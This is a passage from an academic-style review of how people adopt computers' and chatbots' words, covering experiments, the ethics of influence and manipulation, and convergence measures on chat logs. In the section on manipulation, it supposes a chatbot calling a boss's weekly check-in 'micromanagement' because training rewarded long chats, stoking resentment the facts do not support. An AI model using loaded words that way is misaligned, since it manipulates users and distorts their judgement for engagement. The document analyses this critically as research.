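Social accommodation depends on how the user regards the chatbot. Someone who admires how it writes might use its words elsewhere, while someone who is only being polite would have no reason to. Giles and Gardikiotis (2025), in *Communication Accommodation Theory*, ask whether people accommodate to machines because they like them, identify with them, want to make a good impression or fear them. They conclude that the answer depends on the situation, what people already believe about machines and how each side adapts.

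A partner can also change how someone talks by alienating them. The Welsh learners' accents broadened in response to what the English-sounding man said, but a measure that counted only movement toward his accent would not have detected the change. Similarly, a user who dislikes a chatbot's phrasing might start avoiding words they used to use, and a count of shared words would show only that the user and the chatbot had fewer words in common.

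## Do people take up a computer's words for the same reasons?

The computers that people talked to in the 1990s had small vocabularies, so users had a practical reason to copy a computer's words: it might not recognize others. That reason seldom applies when talking with a friend, and today's chatbots can interpret almost anything a user types. Whether people still copy a chatbot's words, and why, depends partly on how much they copied earlier computers to avoid being misunderstood.

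### "College" and "school"

Brennan describes two experiments in which students asked a computer about a small database of made-up people. In one they typed, and in the other they spoke and heard a synthesised voice. A person secretly controlled the computer's replies, a setup known as a Wizard of Oz experiment. The database had no labels, so students had to choose their own words for its contents. When a student asked what college Aida attended, the system might reply that "the school Aida attends is Williams".

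In what the conversation analyst Gail Jefferson calls an embedded correction, the system answered the student but substituted another word for the student's without comment. In an exposed correction, the system first asked "by college, do you mean school?" and answered once the student said yes. A third of the system's answers contained embedded corrections, a third contained exposed ones, and the rest kept the student's own word.

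After an exposed correction, students used the system's word at the next opportunity 94% of the time in text and 88% in speech. After an embedded one, they did so 37% of the time in text and 58% in speech. The lower figures are more interesting because an exposed correction is close to an instruction to use the system's word, whereas after an embedded correction the students had already seen that the system understood "college".

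Brennan also varied whether students returned to an item at once or only after asking about several others. She reasoned that if students took up the word only when they returned at once, priming was probably the cause, whereas uptake after a delay would suggest a strategy. After embedded corrections, the delay reduced uptake by 38 percentage points in speech and 19 in text. Combined with the averages, this implies uptake fell from about 77% to 39% in speech and from about 47% to 28% in text. Much of the effect faded quickly, as priming would, but a good part remained after the delay.

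Brennan compared the 58% rate for speech with rates of 46% to 52% from her card-matching experiments with Clark, and concluded from this that people are at least as likely to adopt a computer's terms as another person's. The comparison is loose, because the 58% measures how often students gave up their own word for the system's, while the card-matching rates measure how often speakers kept a detailed name, such as "the loafer", that they had already been using with their partner. The rate for text, 37%, is also lower than either card-matching rate.

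Brennan cautions that even if people adopted terms from computers and from other people at the same rate, their reasons might differ. Two people can negotiate over a term, but most computer systems of the time could not, and their users probably knew it. She mentions Justina Ohaeri's proposal that people adopt a system's terms to avoid errors, because they expect the system to be inflexible.

### Changing only what people believe

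To test that proposal, researchers need a partner that behaves identically whether people think it is human or machine. *The role of beliefs in lexical alignment* (Branigan, Pickering and colleagues, 2011) reported five experiments with such a partner. Participants believed they were playing a picture game with either another person or a computer. They took turns with this partner at naming pictures and picking out the ones the partner named, but all the partner's responses were scripted.

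Participants tended to repeat their partner's name for a picture in both typed and spoken versions of the game. They did this more when they believed their partner was a computer than when they believed it was a person, and more when the computer was presented as less capable.

People can be much more likely to adopt a partner's word when they think the partner is a computer. In their 2010 review, Branigan and colleagues describe a typed version of the game in which each test picture had a name that people strongly preferred, such as "bench", and an acceptable one they rarely chose, such as "seat". Participants first named the bench twice, and each time the screen showed that their partner had picked the right picture. Then the partner called it a "seat". When participants next named it, they switched to the partner's word 67% of the time if they thought the partner was a computer, and 15%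 of the time if they thought it was a person.

In another experiment from the review, every participant knew that the partner was a computer. While the program appeared to start up, some saw a screen labelled "Basic version", with a 1987 copyright date and a magazine review that praised its low price. Others saw an "Advanced version" with a current date and a review that stressed its high price and sophisticated features. The program then behaved the same way for everyone and made no errors. Participants still rated the advanced version as more competent, and they repeated more of the basic version's words.

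Priming alone can't explain these differences, because the word on the screen was the same in each case. Social accommodation doesn't explain them well either, because Branigan and colleagues see no reason why people would be more anxious to please a computer than a person. Audience design does predict the results if people expect computers, especially old and cheap ones, to know few words.

Priming may still explain the copying that occurs with every partner. In an experiment on grammar, participants copied a sentence structure equally from supposed people and supposed computers when the verb changed, but copied more from the supposed computers when the verb stayed the same. Branigan and colleagues suggest that the repeated verb made participants more aware that they could choose a structure, so they could adapt on purpose.

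The "bench" result is odd if people were only trying to be understood, because the computer had already correctly identified the bench twice from the participant's own word. Such evidence of understanding does make a difference with human partners. In *Lexical Alignment to Non-native Speakers*, Ivanova, Branigan and colleagues found that native English speakers who couldn't see how well their partners were matching the pictures copied more from non-native partners than from native ones. Another group, who could see this, copied equally from both.

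Branigan and colleagues conclude that people start by assuming a computer can understand little and don't readily change their minds. Participants may also have taken the new word as a correction, much like the one from "college" to "school". A person who says "seat" after hearing "bench" may just be talking loosely, whereas a computer that does so could seem to be showing the name it has stored.

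### When the kind of partner makes no difference

Other experiments have not found that people copy computers more than they copy other people. Cowan and Branigan (2015), in *Does voice anthropomorphism affect lexical alignment in speech-based human-computer dialogue?*, ran a spoken Wizard of Oz experiment in which some computer voices sounded more human than others. Speakers tended very strongly to use their partner's words, whether the partner was a person or a computer, and a more human-like voice did not change this.

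People in a preliminary study did rate the robotic voice as less competent, more basic and less flexible than the human-like one, Cowan reports in *Let's Talk about Dialogue*. A similar experiment on grammar also found that people copied all partners equally. Cowan considers priming the better explanation for both results.

It isn't clear why a basic-looking start-up screen should affect how much people copy a computer's words when a robotic voice doesn't. If nearly all the speakers were already copying nearly all the time, the voice could hardly have increased it. A voice is also a vaguer clue to what a program can understand than the label "Basic version". Cowan suggests that beliefs about a computer may matter more when its limits become obvious, for example after an error, or when being understood is critical.

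Errors don't always push people toward the computer's words. In *Do (and say) as I say*, Koulouri, Lauria and Macredie (2014) studied how users and a system come to use the same words in a simulated human-computer dialogue. When errors occurred, users tended to bring in new words, and this process was temporarily disrupted. Koulouri and colleagues still think much of the copying was strategic, because users relied on it to make up for having less visual information.

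More recent experiments also found that people copied supposed humans and computers about equally. In *Linguistic alignment of redundancy usage in human-human and human-computer interaction*, Dunn and Cai (2025) studied whether people copy a partner's habit of giving unnecessary detail, such as saying "blue square" when there is only one square. The scripted partner either always did this or never did. Dunn and Cai recruited 114, 114 and 117 British adults for three experiments and analysed the responses of 93, 91 and 91, excluding the others mainly because they didn't believe what they had been told about their partner.

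In the first experiment, participants gave unnecessary detail in 56% of their descriptions with a wordy partner and 16% with a concise one. The gap was at least as large in the other two experiments. In the second, the partner's adjectives never fitted the shapes that participants had to describe, so participants must have picked up the habit of adding detail rather than the words themselves. There was no reliable difference in any of the experiments between how much participants copied partners they believed were people and partners they believed were computers.

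Participants also rated their partner's competence out of seven. In the first two experiments, they rated computers about as highly as people (6.56 against 6.71 in the first). If people copy more from computers only because they think computers are less competent, they should copy both equally when they rate both equally. But in the third experiment, where the computer had a robotic voice, participants rated it reliably lower than the human partner (6.16 against 6.64) and still copied both equally. Both ratings are high, so the difference may have been too small to affect what participants said.

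In the third experiment, participants copied more from partners they considered more competent, but only when those partners were concise. Participants may have left out unnecessary detail because they trusted a competent partner to manage without it, which would be audience design rather than a sign of respect.

### An agent that knows only its own words

Most of these experiments changed what people believed about the computer, but Ostrand, Ferreira and Piorkowski (2023), in *Rapid Lexical Alignment to a Conversational Agent*, changed what it could understand. They asked students at the University of California San Diego to order supplies for a company with the help of a simulated agent. In each of six rounds, the agent named eight items and the student found each one in a catalogue, then ordered the same items by typing their names. Of the 48 items, 23 had two acceptable names, and the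 agent always used the less common one, such as "sofa" for what most students would call a "couch".

Each of four groups had 30 students. For one group, the agent accepted "couch" as well as "sofa". For another, it accepted "couch" half the time, at random, and for a third it always responded to "couch" with an error message. The fourth group ordered the items without first seeing the agent's names for them.

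| What the agent understood | Students' use of the agent's word |
|---|---|
| Both names | 66.5% |
| The more common name only half the time | 72.2% |
| Only its own name | 76.4% |
| Both names, but students never saw the agent's word | 21.7% |

Among the three groups that saw the agent's words, only the groups with the highest and lowest rates of using them differed reliably. Students who had seen "sofa" used it about 45 percentage points more often than those who hadn't, even when the agent would have understood "couch". When the agent always failed to understand "couch", the rate was only another 10 points higher.

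Ostrand and colleagues think most of the 45 points came from students' prior assumptions. They believe people expect conversational agents to understand little, so they copy an agent's words by default. They doubt that priming alone was responsible, because an average of seven other items came between seeing a name and typing it, and because priming should have affected all three groups equally.

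The second argument shows that priming can't explain the extra 10 points, but not how much of the 45 points came from priming. A rise of that size also doesn't require low expectations of machines. In the map experiment by Suffill and colleagues, hearing a person use the less usual name raised its use about 40 percentage points above the rate for people naming the pictures alone. The increases are similar, though the two experiments used different tasks and pictures.

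If the students were copying as a precaution, those whose agent understood both names should have copied less as the rounds went on. They didn't, and the rates in the other groups didn't change reliably either. However, a student who typed "sofa" every time would never have discovered that "couch" worked too. Similarly, people who repeat a chatbot's words as a precaution may get little evidence that they don't need to.

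### Language models as partners

The agent in that study followed simple rules, but a language model can respond to what a person writes and move toward the person's words, which may change how far the person needs to move. Cazalets, Janssens and colleagues (2025), in *Human Alignment*, examined this with a game in which two players try to arrive at the same word. Each player types a word, and both words appear at the same time. The players then choose new words, usually between the last two, until they match or reach 16 rounds. Neither may repeat any earlier word.

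In one game, a person began with "sunshine" and the model with "cellar". Next, the person typed "stairs" and the model "rays". Each had moved toward the other's previous word, so their words still didn't match. They both gave "door" in the seventh round.

Twenty British adults played games with the model GPT-4o and with other people. The label on the screen was sometimes false, presenting a person as an AI or the model as a human. Cazalets and colleagues analysed 89 games between people and 139 between a person and the model. The success rates, 78% and 72%, didn't differ reliably. Successful pairs of people needed fewer rounds, an average of 6.4 compared with 8.4 for games with the model.

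Players also chose words less closely related to their partner's previous word when playing with the model. The labels had no detectable effect on this or on the number of rounds. Cazalets and colleagues suggest that the model moved toward people's words more than a human would, and that people noticed this and stayed near their own words so the model could move toward them. If so, people were responding to how their partner played rather than to what they believed it was.

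In this unusual case, people moved less toward a machine than toward each other. But the game forbids players from reusing any word, so it measures something closer to shared associations than uptake. The model's vocabulary may also have differed from the players', which would slow the games without any change in strategy. With only 20 people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of the labels.

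*Mind the Style* (Derner, Kučera and colleagues, 2026) examined an ordinary exchange with a much larger sample. In the study, 470 American adults had eight minutes to find an embassy on a map of a fictional city. A chatbot based on GPT-4.1 guided 312 of them along the same route, but it was warm and encouraging with 155 and brief and businesslike with 157. The other 158 had written instructions and no chatbot, so they provide a comparison for finding the embassy but not for sharing words.

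People who used the friendly chatbot were more satisfied with the conversation than people who used the direct one, with average scores of 102 and 96 on a scale from 19 to 133. They were also more likely to find the embassy (76% against 62%). But they didn't write longer messages, their style was no closer to the chatbot's, and there was no clear evidence that they picked up its more positive vocabulary.

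Derner and colleagues then counted words in 37 categories, such as pronouns, numbers and words about work. In some categories, people used more of these words in conversations where the chatbot did too. After correction for the number of tests, people's word use was reliably correlated with the chatbot's in 13 categories for the direct chatbot and seven for the friendly one. The strongest correlation, for words about work with the direct chatbot, was 0.56, where 1 would be a perfect match in rank. Across both chatbots, people who received more conjunctions used fewer of them.

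These correlations don't show who was following whom. GPT-4.1 replies to the user's messages, so a user who typed more numbers might have received more numbers back. If a user was confused, both the user and the chatbot might also have written more about the same landmark. So the 13 categories are not good evidence that people copied the direct chatbot more.

The lack of any broader effect counts somewhat against social accommodation, since people enjoyed the friendly chatbot more but didn't talk more like it. Shen and Wang likewise found that people liked a partner more for reusing their words if they thought the partner was a person, but hardly any more if they thought it was a computer. But asking the way to an embassy gives people little reason to be chatty, and someone who talks to a friendly chatbot about their boss for an hour might behave differently.

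### If the machine understands everything

If people reuse a machine's words mainly to be understood, they should do so less as they learn that language models understand nearly everything. If the cause is priming, how well the model understands them should make no difference. If people reuse the words because they respect the model as a writer, they might do so more as models improve.

The "Basic version" experiment is the clearest evidence that reuse should fall, because participants copied less when they thought more of the computer, although nothing else had changed. Ostrand and colleagues' results suggest that the fall would be limited, since students whose agent understood both names still used its word two-thirds of the time. But Ostrand and colleagues believe those students doubted that the agent would understand. If so, the rate could drop further once people came to trust such agents.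 People's beliefs about a machine may lag well behind what it can do.

The tasks in these studies varied too much to show whether the difference between copying computers and copying people has shrunk over time. The early experiments found much more copying of computers, while Dunn and Cai found no difference in 2025, when participants thought the two about equally competent. However, Cowan and Branigan had already found no difference in 2015, even with a voice that people considered basic. Repeating the "bench" experiment with the same pictures and script would be a better test. If people now switched to a supposed computer's "seat" closer to 15% of the time than 67%, low expectations probably caused most of the original difference.

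There is less evidence about respect. People copied the "Basic version" more than the "Advanced" one, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they copied out of respect. But everybody already knows the words "bench" and "seat", so a computer has no special authority over which to use. Respect is more likely to matter when a chatbot supplies a word that the user was struggling to find, such as "micromanagement" for someone trying to describe their boss, but none of these experiments tested that.

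People also have a cooperative reason to keep a partner's word, however large the partner's vocabulary. By the principle of contrast, a new word suggests a new meaning. If someone has been discussing "micromanagement" with a chatbot and then writes "close supervision", the chatbot may treat this as a different, milder complaint, even though it understands both terms. Repeating "micromanagement" makes clear that the problem is the same. People might therefore keep reusing a capable model's words for a reason other than priming or respect.

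## When taking up a word counts as influence

A person may repeat a chatbot's word, such as "micromanagement", to show that they are still talking about the same complaint, and may stop using it when the chat ends. But if they start using the word with friends too, the chatbot may have influenced them, meaning that it caused a change in what they say or think that outlasts the conversation.

A shared word can fail to count as influence in several ways. If the person already complained about "micromanagement" every week, nothing has changed. If they picked up the word from a podcast that morning, the chatbot didn't cause the change. If they drop the word when the chat ends, the change hasn't lasted. Using it for even a few hours afterward counts as a small influence, and the influence is larger the longer they keep using it.

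The definition doesn't require the chatbot to intend anything. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, argues that people tend to respond to a model's output as if a person had produced it, even if they don't believe the model understands anything. Klenk adds that how a technology shapes people's responses can matter morally even though the technology has no intentions. The definition also leaves open whether a change is good or bad.

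### Learning, persuasion and manipulation

In coordination, partners adjust their words to understand each other, and the change may not last beyond the conversation. Learning leaves a lasting change, so learning from a chatbot is a form of influence, and usually a welcome one. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) uses "persuasion" for any influence directed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour. It distinguishes rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons that the person can examine, from manipulation, which deliberately bypasses the person's ability to reason. A chatbot that mentions "micromanagement" in passing might influence how someone talks without trying to persuade them of anything.

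Philosophers disagree about what makes influence manipulative. Most accounts that Robert Noggle discusses in *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026) treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. In an influential version of the first idea, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argued in 2019 that manipulation is hidden influence, which the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of.

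This account bears on shared words because people seldom notice that they are copying a partner. If hidden influence were always manipulation, a flatmate who kept saying "sofa" until the other said it too would be a manipulator. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum avoid this result by requiring that the influencer intend to hide the influence. Their account still has trouble with nagging and guilt trips, which many people consider manipulative even though the target can see what is going on. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) raises the further problem of what exactly has to stay hidden. If it is how the influence was produced, any influential text from a model would be manipulative unless someone disclosed that a model wrote it.

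Trickery fits loaded words better. Noggle proposed in 1996 that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of an ideal, for example by giving them a false belief or an emotion that doesn't suit the situation. Suppose a boss asks for one update a week, and a chatbot calls this "micromanagement" because its training rewarded long chats and aggrieved users stay longer. The word would encourage resentment that the facts don't support. If the boss instead rewrote every email the user sent, the same word would be accurate. The user might adopt it equally readily in both cases, so a count of shared words couldn't distinguish them.

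It is debatable whether the chatbot in this example manipulates anyone, since it may have no intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several possible answers, including dropping the requirement of intent, keeping it and denying that the chatbot manipulates, or saying that it manipulates only in a looser sense. Klenk has proposed that manipulation is a kind of negligence, in which the influencer doesn't care whether the method shows the target any good reasons. The negligent party could also be the designers. A company that rewarded long chats without checking how its model prolonged them could then be responsible for manipulation that nobody there wanted.

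Measuring how much people change doesn't show whether a model manipulated them. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 participants and found that how often a model used manipulative tactics didn't consistently predict how much it changed people's beliefs or behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. Researchers don't need to resolve that dispute to show that a chatbot changed someone's vocabulary.

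Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, suggest a way to judge influence without agreeing on which opinions are correct. Their standard is the deliberative poll, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, discusses an issue in small groups, questions experts and then reports any change of opinion. Hewitt and colleagues had 4,088 Americans talk to six language models. Most participants discussed policy proposals, and the rest discussed travel as a control. Across 65 proposals, the average shifts after the policy chats tended to resemble those in earlier deliberative polls.

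That is mildly reassuring, but people can reach the same opinion by different routes, as Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge. The gap between Democrats and Republicans also narrowed in the polls but not after the chats. A similar standard for words might be the terms people choose after hearing several others describe the same thing in different ways. If a chatbot's users chose much the same terms, its influence would be easier to defend.

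### An argument in five premises

The argument that shared words reveal a model's influence has five premises:

1. The person uses words that the model introduced.
2. They would not have used them otherwise.
3. The use outlasts the conversation and reaches other listeners.
4. The word brings a way of seeing or a judgement with it.
5. The model shifts its users' words more than they shift its words.

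People who cite shared words as evidence may have quite different conclusions in mind, and some of these need fewer premises than others.

| Conclusion | 1. Model introduced the word | 2. No use otherwise | 3. Use lasts and spreads | 4. Word carries a view | 5. Model shifts users more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person coordinated with the model | Needed | Needed | | | |
| The model influenced the person's language | Needed | Needed | Needed | | |
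| The model influenced the person's thought | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed | |
| A few companies have concentrated influence over language | Needed | Needed | Needed | | Needed |

The claim that a few companies influence how people think requires all five premises. Either claim about companies also depends on a fact outside the argument, that a small number of companies supply the models most people use.

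The second premise has to be true of the use of the word that the conclusion is about, whether that is in the chat or later. Someone might write "micromanagement" in a chat only because the chatbot had just used it, but say it to a friend a week later because their sister uses the word all the time.

Influence on thought requires a similar check. Someone who has resented their boss for years may finally get a word for it from a chatbot and still hold the same opinion as before. The fourth premise is then true of the word, but the chatbot hasn't changed the person's mind. A chatbot might also convince someone that their boss is overbearing without the person taking up any of its words, so a lack of shared words doesn't rule out influence on thought.

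The fifth premise could refer to shifts within a conversation or to shifts that last. Imagine that a model takes up 30% of its users' terms while they take up 10% of its terms. The model shifts more within the chats. But if the users keep some of the new words and the model starts the next chat unchanged, only the users have changed in a lasting way. A claim about companies' influence needs the premise to hold for lasting shifts. If the company trains later models on users' chats, users' words could have a lasting effect on the model too, although each user would contribute very little.

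### Five cases

A programmer describes an intermittent bug to a chatbot, which explains that it is a "race condition", meaning that the result depends on which of two operations finishes first. The programmer then starts using the term with colleagues. The chatbot has influenced both the programmer's language and thought, because the programmer can now recognise a type of bug that used to seem like bad luck. This is also ordinary learning, since a textbook or a colleague would have taught the same term. The new word reflects the profession's usage rather than a preference of the model's, so the case is not evidence that companies have concentrated influence, even if millions of programmers learn the term this way.

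Another programmer notices that they now say "seams" for the boundaries between parts of a program. They already had a word for these, which their colleagues understood. If they never said "seams" before using the chatbot and nobody around them says it, this is a good example of influence on language. It is less clear whether the chatbot also influenced their thinking. By the principle of contrast, "seams" should mean something slightly different from "boundaries", and it does suggest places where things join rather than places where they stop, but the programmer may design software exactly as before.

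In the third case, a chatbot tells someone who is afraid of losing their job that they are "catastrophizing", or treating the worst outcome as if it were likely, and they begin to describe their own worries that way. The word implies that the fear is exaggerated. Adopting it could bring relief and useful self-knowledge to someone whose job is safe, but it could discourage someone whose employer has just announced layoffs from looking for other work when they should. The chatbot may have been equally sincere, or equally careless, in both situations. Using the word also doesn't prove that the person agrees with it, since they might tell a friend, "The chatbot says I'm catastrophizing, but I've seen the company's accounts."

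In Brennan's database experiments, a user who says "school" instead of "college" only until the query succeeds has coordinated without being influenced. Kelman (2006), in *Interests, Relationships, Identities*, offers an explanation of why some changes end this way. Kelman distinguishes three processes. In compliance, people go along to gain a reward or avoid a penalty. In identification, they do so to maintain a relationship that matters to how they see themselves, and in internalization, because the new behaviour fits their own values. Behaviour adopted through compliance appears only while the influencer can observe it. Behaviour adopted through identification appears when the relationship is on the person's mind, and internalized behaviour appears whenever the relevant values come up.

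In an experiment published in 1958, Kelman played Black college freshmen a recorded interview about the Supreme Court's 1954 decision on school segregation. Depending on the group, the speaker seemed to have power over rewards, or seemed attractive, credible, or none of these. Students then gave their opinions on three questionnaires. The powerful speaker's effect depended on whether the speaker could see their answers, and the attractive speaker's effect depended on whether students had the speaker in mind. The credible speaker's effect depended on neither condition.

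The "school" user resembles the students who heard the powerful speaker, since the system controls the answer the user wants. Heavy uptake under such conditions may even go with less lasting change. In Kelman's doctoral research, seventh-graders heard a message about comic books that contradicted their own attitudes and then wrote essays. Those given strong instructions and an attractive reward for agreeing conformed most in their essays, but those given more freedom changed their attitudes more. If words work like attitudes, a chatbot that accepted only its own terms would produce the most uptake but the least influence. But words may work differently, since a user who repeats "school" many times, even if only to get answers, could find that the word comes more easily later.

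A user might ask a chatbot for an email and send the text as written, including "delve", a word the user never says. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, point out that a word can get into a text this way without entering the writer's own vocabulary. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) treats it as an open question whether the sharp rise of AI-associated words since 2022 reflects people using a tool or a change in their own language. Pasting a word doesn't count as taking it up, because the model wrote it and the user only passed it on. But the recipient might take it up, so pasted text can help spread a model's vocabulary even if it never changes how the sender talks.

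### The benign view

People get their words from parents, teachers, colleagues, novels and television, and usually don't remember where they learned each one. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026) describes language models as having joined the community that maintains human language. On the benign view, they are members like any other, and useful because they can supply technical terms from nearly every field. A person who learns "race condition" from a chatbot is no worse off than one who learns it from a colleague.

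Sharing terms also saves a great deal of effort, as it did for the pairs who named tangrams, and a chatbot user who refused to adopt any of the chatbot's terms would lose that benefit. Brennan recommended that designers take advantage of people's readiness to copy by making a system consistently use only terms it can also recognize, so that users will pick up those terms. This is a deliberate attempt to shape what users say, but it seems to harm no one.

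Taking up a word also doesn't commit anyone to a belief, since people can go along with a term just for the conversation. Yakura and colleagues describe the uptake in their chatbot experiment as similar in size to that found in conversations between people. If so, someone who objects to the chatbot's effect in a single conversation should object just as much to a friend's effect.

### The worried view

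Unlike a friend, a chatbot has the same conversation with millions of people, so an effect that is ordinary in one conversation can be unprecedented in total. Suppose one in a hundred people who regularly talk to a speaker switch from "boundaries" to "seams". If the speaker is a programmer with a hundred colleagues, one person switches, and colleagues with other favourite words pull people in other directions. A chatbot with a hundred million users would shift a million people toward the same word.

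Yakura and colleagues compare this arrangement to early broadcasting, in which a few sources reached a large audience. They also simulated a network of speakers who copy each other, with one speaker who never gives up a favoured word. The word spread much further when that speaker was a hub connected to many others than when it was an ordinary member, and it reached speakers with no direct link to the hub. The simulation shows how much a speaker's position can matter, but it assumes that this speaker never changes, so it can't show how closely real models resemble it.

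People also seem to have little chance to resist. Only 3% of the participants in Yakura and colleagues' experiment noticed the pattern in the chatbot's vocabulary, and people who don't notice where a word came from can't ask whether its source deserves to be copied. This point is weak on its own, because people rarely notice when they copy each other either. It is more serious when one model talks to a great many people, since a mistake or bias in its vocabulary could spread into their speech unexamined.

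A defender of chatbots might reply that a model has to call the boss's behaviour something, and that every available word will push the user one way or another. People have defended nudges, which are subtle influences meant to improve people's choices, on similar grounds. For example, a doctor has to present an operation's results as a survival rate or a death rate, and patients are more likely to agree to the operation if they hear the survival rate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample in which Jones can't help bumping into people on a crowded subway train, but that doesn't entitle him to shove a rival for a job out of the door to make him miss the interview. A company that deliberately gave its model loaded words to sway users would be like Jones shoving his rival. A model that came to use "delve" often through training, without anyone choosing it, is more like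 a passenger who bumps into someone by accident.

The two views conflict less than they appear to, because the benign view is mainly about individual speakers, who usually gain a useful word, while the worried view is mainly about the whole language. Even the effect on the whole language needn't be serious. If a million programmers say "seams", the language becomes a little more uniform, but programmers can still think whatever they like about software. It would matter more if a million frightened people learned to call their fears "catastrophizing", because some of those fears will be justified. The more serious worry therefore depends on people adopting a word's judgement along with the word, which is harder to establish than a change in vocabulary.

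### Evidence that would move each side

High uptake during chats doesn't favour either view, because both sides expect it. Supporters of the benign view should reconsider if people keep using a model's word with listeners who understood the word they used before, since saving effort wouldn't explain that. They should be even more concerned if people act on a judgement implied by a word when they would have rejected the same judgement in a plain sentence, because that would suggest they had accepted it without thinking it through.

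People who hold the worried view would have less reason for concern if users stopped using most of the words when the chat ended, or if users who learned where they got a word could easily decide whether to keep it. They would also have less reason to worry about concentration if users of the same model picked up different words, depending on their work and interests. The most useful comparison would be with people who spent the same amount of time talking to various other people. If their vocabularies changed as much and became as similar, there would be little reason to single out the models.

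## Measuring which side moves, and what chat logs show

The claim that a few companies have concentrated influence over language requires evidence that models shift their users' words more than users shift the models' words. Testing this requires measuring each side's shift separately. *Coordinating Chaos* (Litterer, Jurgens and Card, 2025) reviewed 25 measures of how conversation partners come to use similar language, and most compute only how close the two speakers are, without separating each speaker's shift.

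One popular score takes the share of each speaker's words that fall in a category, such as pronouns. It divides the difference between the shares by their sum and subtracts the result from 1. If pronouns make up 6% of a user's words and 2% of a chatbot's, the score is 1 − 4/8, or 0.5. The score rises to 1 if the user drops to 2%, if the chatbot goes up to 6%, or if both move to 4%. Two speakers who used pronouns at the same rate from the start would also score 1, though neither moved.

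Chang and Wang (2025), in *Convergence, Reciprocity, and Asymmetry*, used this score on PRISM, a collection of 8,011 chats between people from 75 countries and models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. To find out who was adapting to whom, they had to add a Granger test, which checks whether one side's past word use improves predictions of the other's. But if a user pastes in a contract, both sides may start using legal words because of it, one a little later than the other, and the test can wrongly indicate that one adapted to the other.

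Chang and Wang also reported that 58 of 98 word categories showed growing similarity as chats went on. But they counted a category as growing if its similarity rose faster than average. Roughly half of any set of categories will meet that test, even if the speakers are drifting apart overall.

### A measure with a direction

Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee (2011), in *Chameleons in imagined conversations*, used a measure of convergence that treats the two speakers separately. To find out how far B converges to A on a feature, such as articles, they looked at B's replies to messages in which A had used the feature, and worked out what share of those replies also had it. Then they subtracted the share of all B's replies to A that had it:

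Convergence of B to A = P(B uses it, given that A just did) − P(B uses it)

The subtraction is necessary because B may use the feature often anyway. A negative result means B uses it less than usual after A does. Swapping the speakers gives A's convergence to B, which can be quite different.

Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee preferred this measure to an ordinary correlation because a correlation counts a mismatch when only B, the person replying, uses an article, just as it does when only A does. But if A's message is just "What?", nobody would expect B's reply to avoid articles.

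Suppose researchers follow one noun through 1,000 user replies to a model and 1,000 model replies to users.

| | User replying to model | Model replying to user |
|---|---|---|
| Partner's messages with the noun | 200 | 50 |
| Replies with the noun | 50 | 200 |
| Replies with the noun just after the partner used it | 30 | 40 |
| Rate just after the partner used it | 30/200 = 0.15 | 40/50 = 0.80 |
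| Usual rate | 50/1,000 = 0.05 | 200/1,000 = 0.20 |
| Convergence | 0.10 | 0.60 |

The model converges six times as strongly as the user. (Subtracting the rate after messages without the noun, instead of the usual rate, would give slightly higher figures of 0.125 and 0.63.)

The model's score is six times the user's, but the model produced only 1.5 times as many matches beyond chance. If each side had ignored the other, about 10 of the user's replies and 10 of the model's would still have matched, since 5% of 200 and 20% of 50 are both 10. The user produced 20 more matches than that, and the model produced 30 more. The gap in the scores is wider because the user had 200 chances to reuse the noun and the model had only 50. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee give the general relation: convergence multiplied by the partner's rate of use equals the covariance, a symmetrical measure of how two things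 vary together. Here the covariance is 0.02 for the user and 0.03 for the model. The directional measure shows how strongly a speaker responds when the partner uses a word, but not how many words each speaker got from the other.

The partner's rate of use also limits the score. *Echoes of Power* (Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Lee and colleagues, 2011) points out that the score can't exceed 1 minus that rate. If a model used "the" in every message, a user's convergence on "the" would be zero whatever the user wrote, because there would be no messages without it for comparison. The speaker's own rate of use limits the score too. The user in the table wrote the noun only 50 times, so even if every one of those uses had followed the model's, the user's score would have been 0.20. The model could have reached 0.80. The user's actual score was half of its maximum, and the model's was three-quarters.

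### ChatGPT and its users

In *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, Blevins (2026) applied the directional measure to WildChat, a collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to share. Blevins took up to 5,000 chats in each of eight languages, with two to ten exchanges per chat, and averaged noun convergence over the 100 most frequent nouns. In most of the languages, including English, these nouns also had to have at least one synonym, so that using them was a choice.

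For comparison, Blevins used two collections of English conversations between people. DailyDialog contains everyday conversations, and the Ubuntu collection contains online chats in which one person helps another with a technical problem.

| Who is converging (English) | Nouns | Function words |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT toward users | 0.442 | 0.068 |
| Users toward ChatGPT | 0.141 | 0.035 |
| People in everyday conversations | 0.132 | 0.036 |
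| People asking for technical help | 0.104 | 0.022 |
| People giving technical help | 0.103 | 0.020 |

On average, ChatGPT was 44 percentage points more likely than usual to use a noun in its reply if the user had used it, while users were 14 points more likely to use a noun if ChatGPT had. ChatGPT converged more than its users in all eight languages, three to four times as much for nouns and about two to three times as much for function words.

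Blevins concludes that people converge to a language model no differently than they would to another person. This agrees with experiments such as Dunn and Cai's, in which people copied their partner equally whether it was presented as a computer or a human. But Blevins's comparison is rough, because the everyday conversations are exercises composed by language learners rather than spontaneous talk, the collections differ in topic and message length, and Blevins had no conversations between people in the other seven languages.

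Negations, such as "not" and "never", did stand out. Users converged to ChatGPT on them with a score of 0.081, while neither collection of human conversations showed reliable convergence on them. ChatGPT's own score for negations was 0.213, which Blevins suggests may have driven the users' score.

### Holding the human side still

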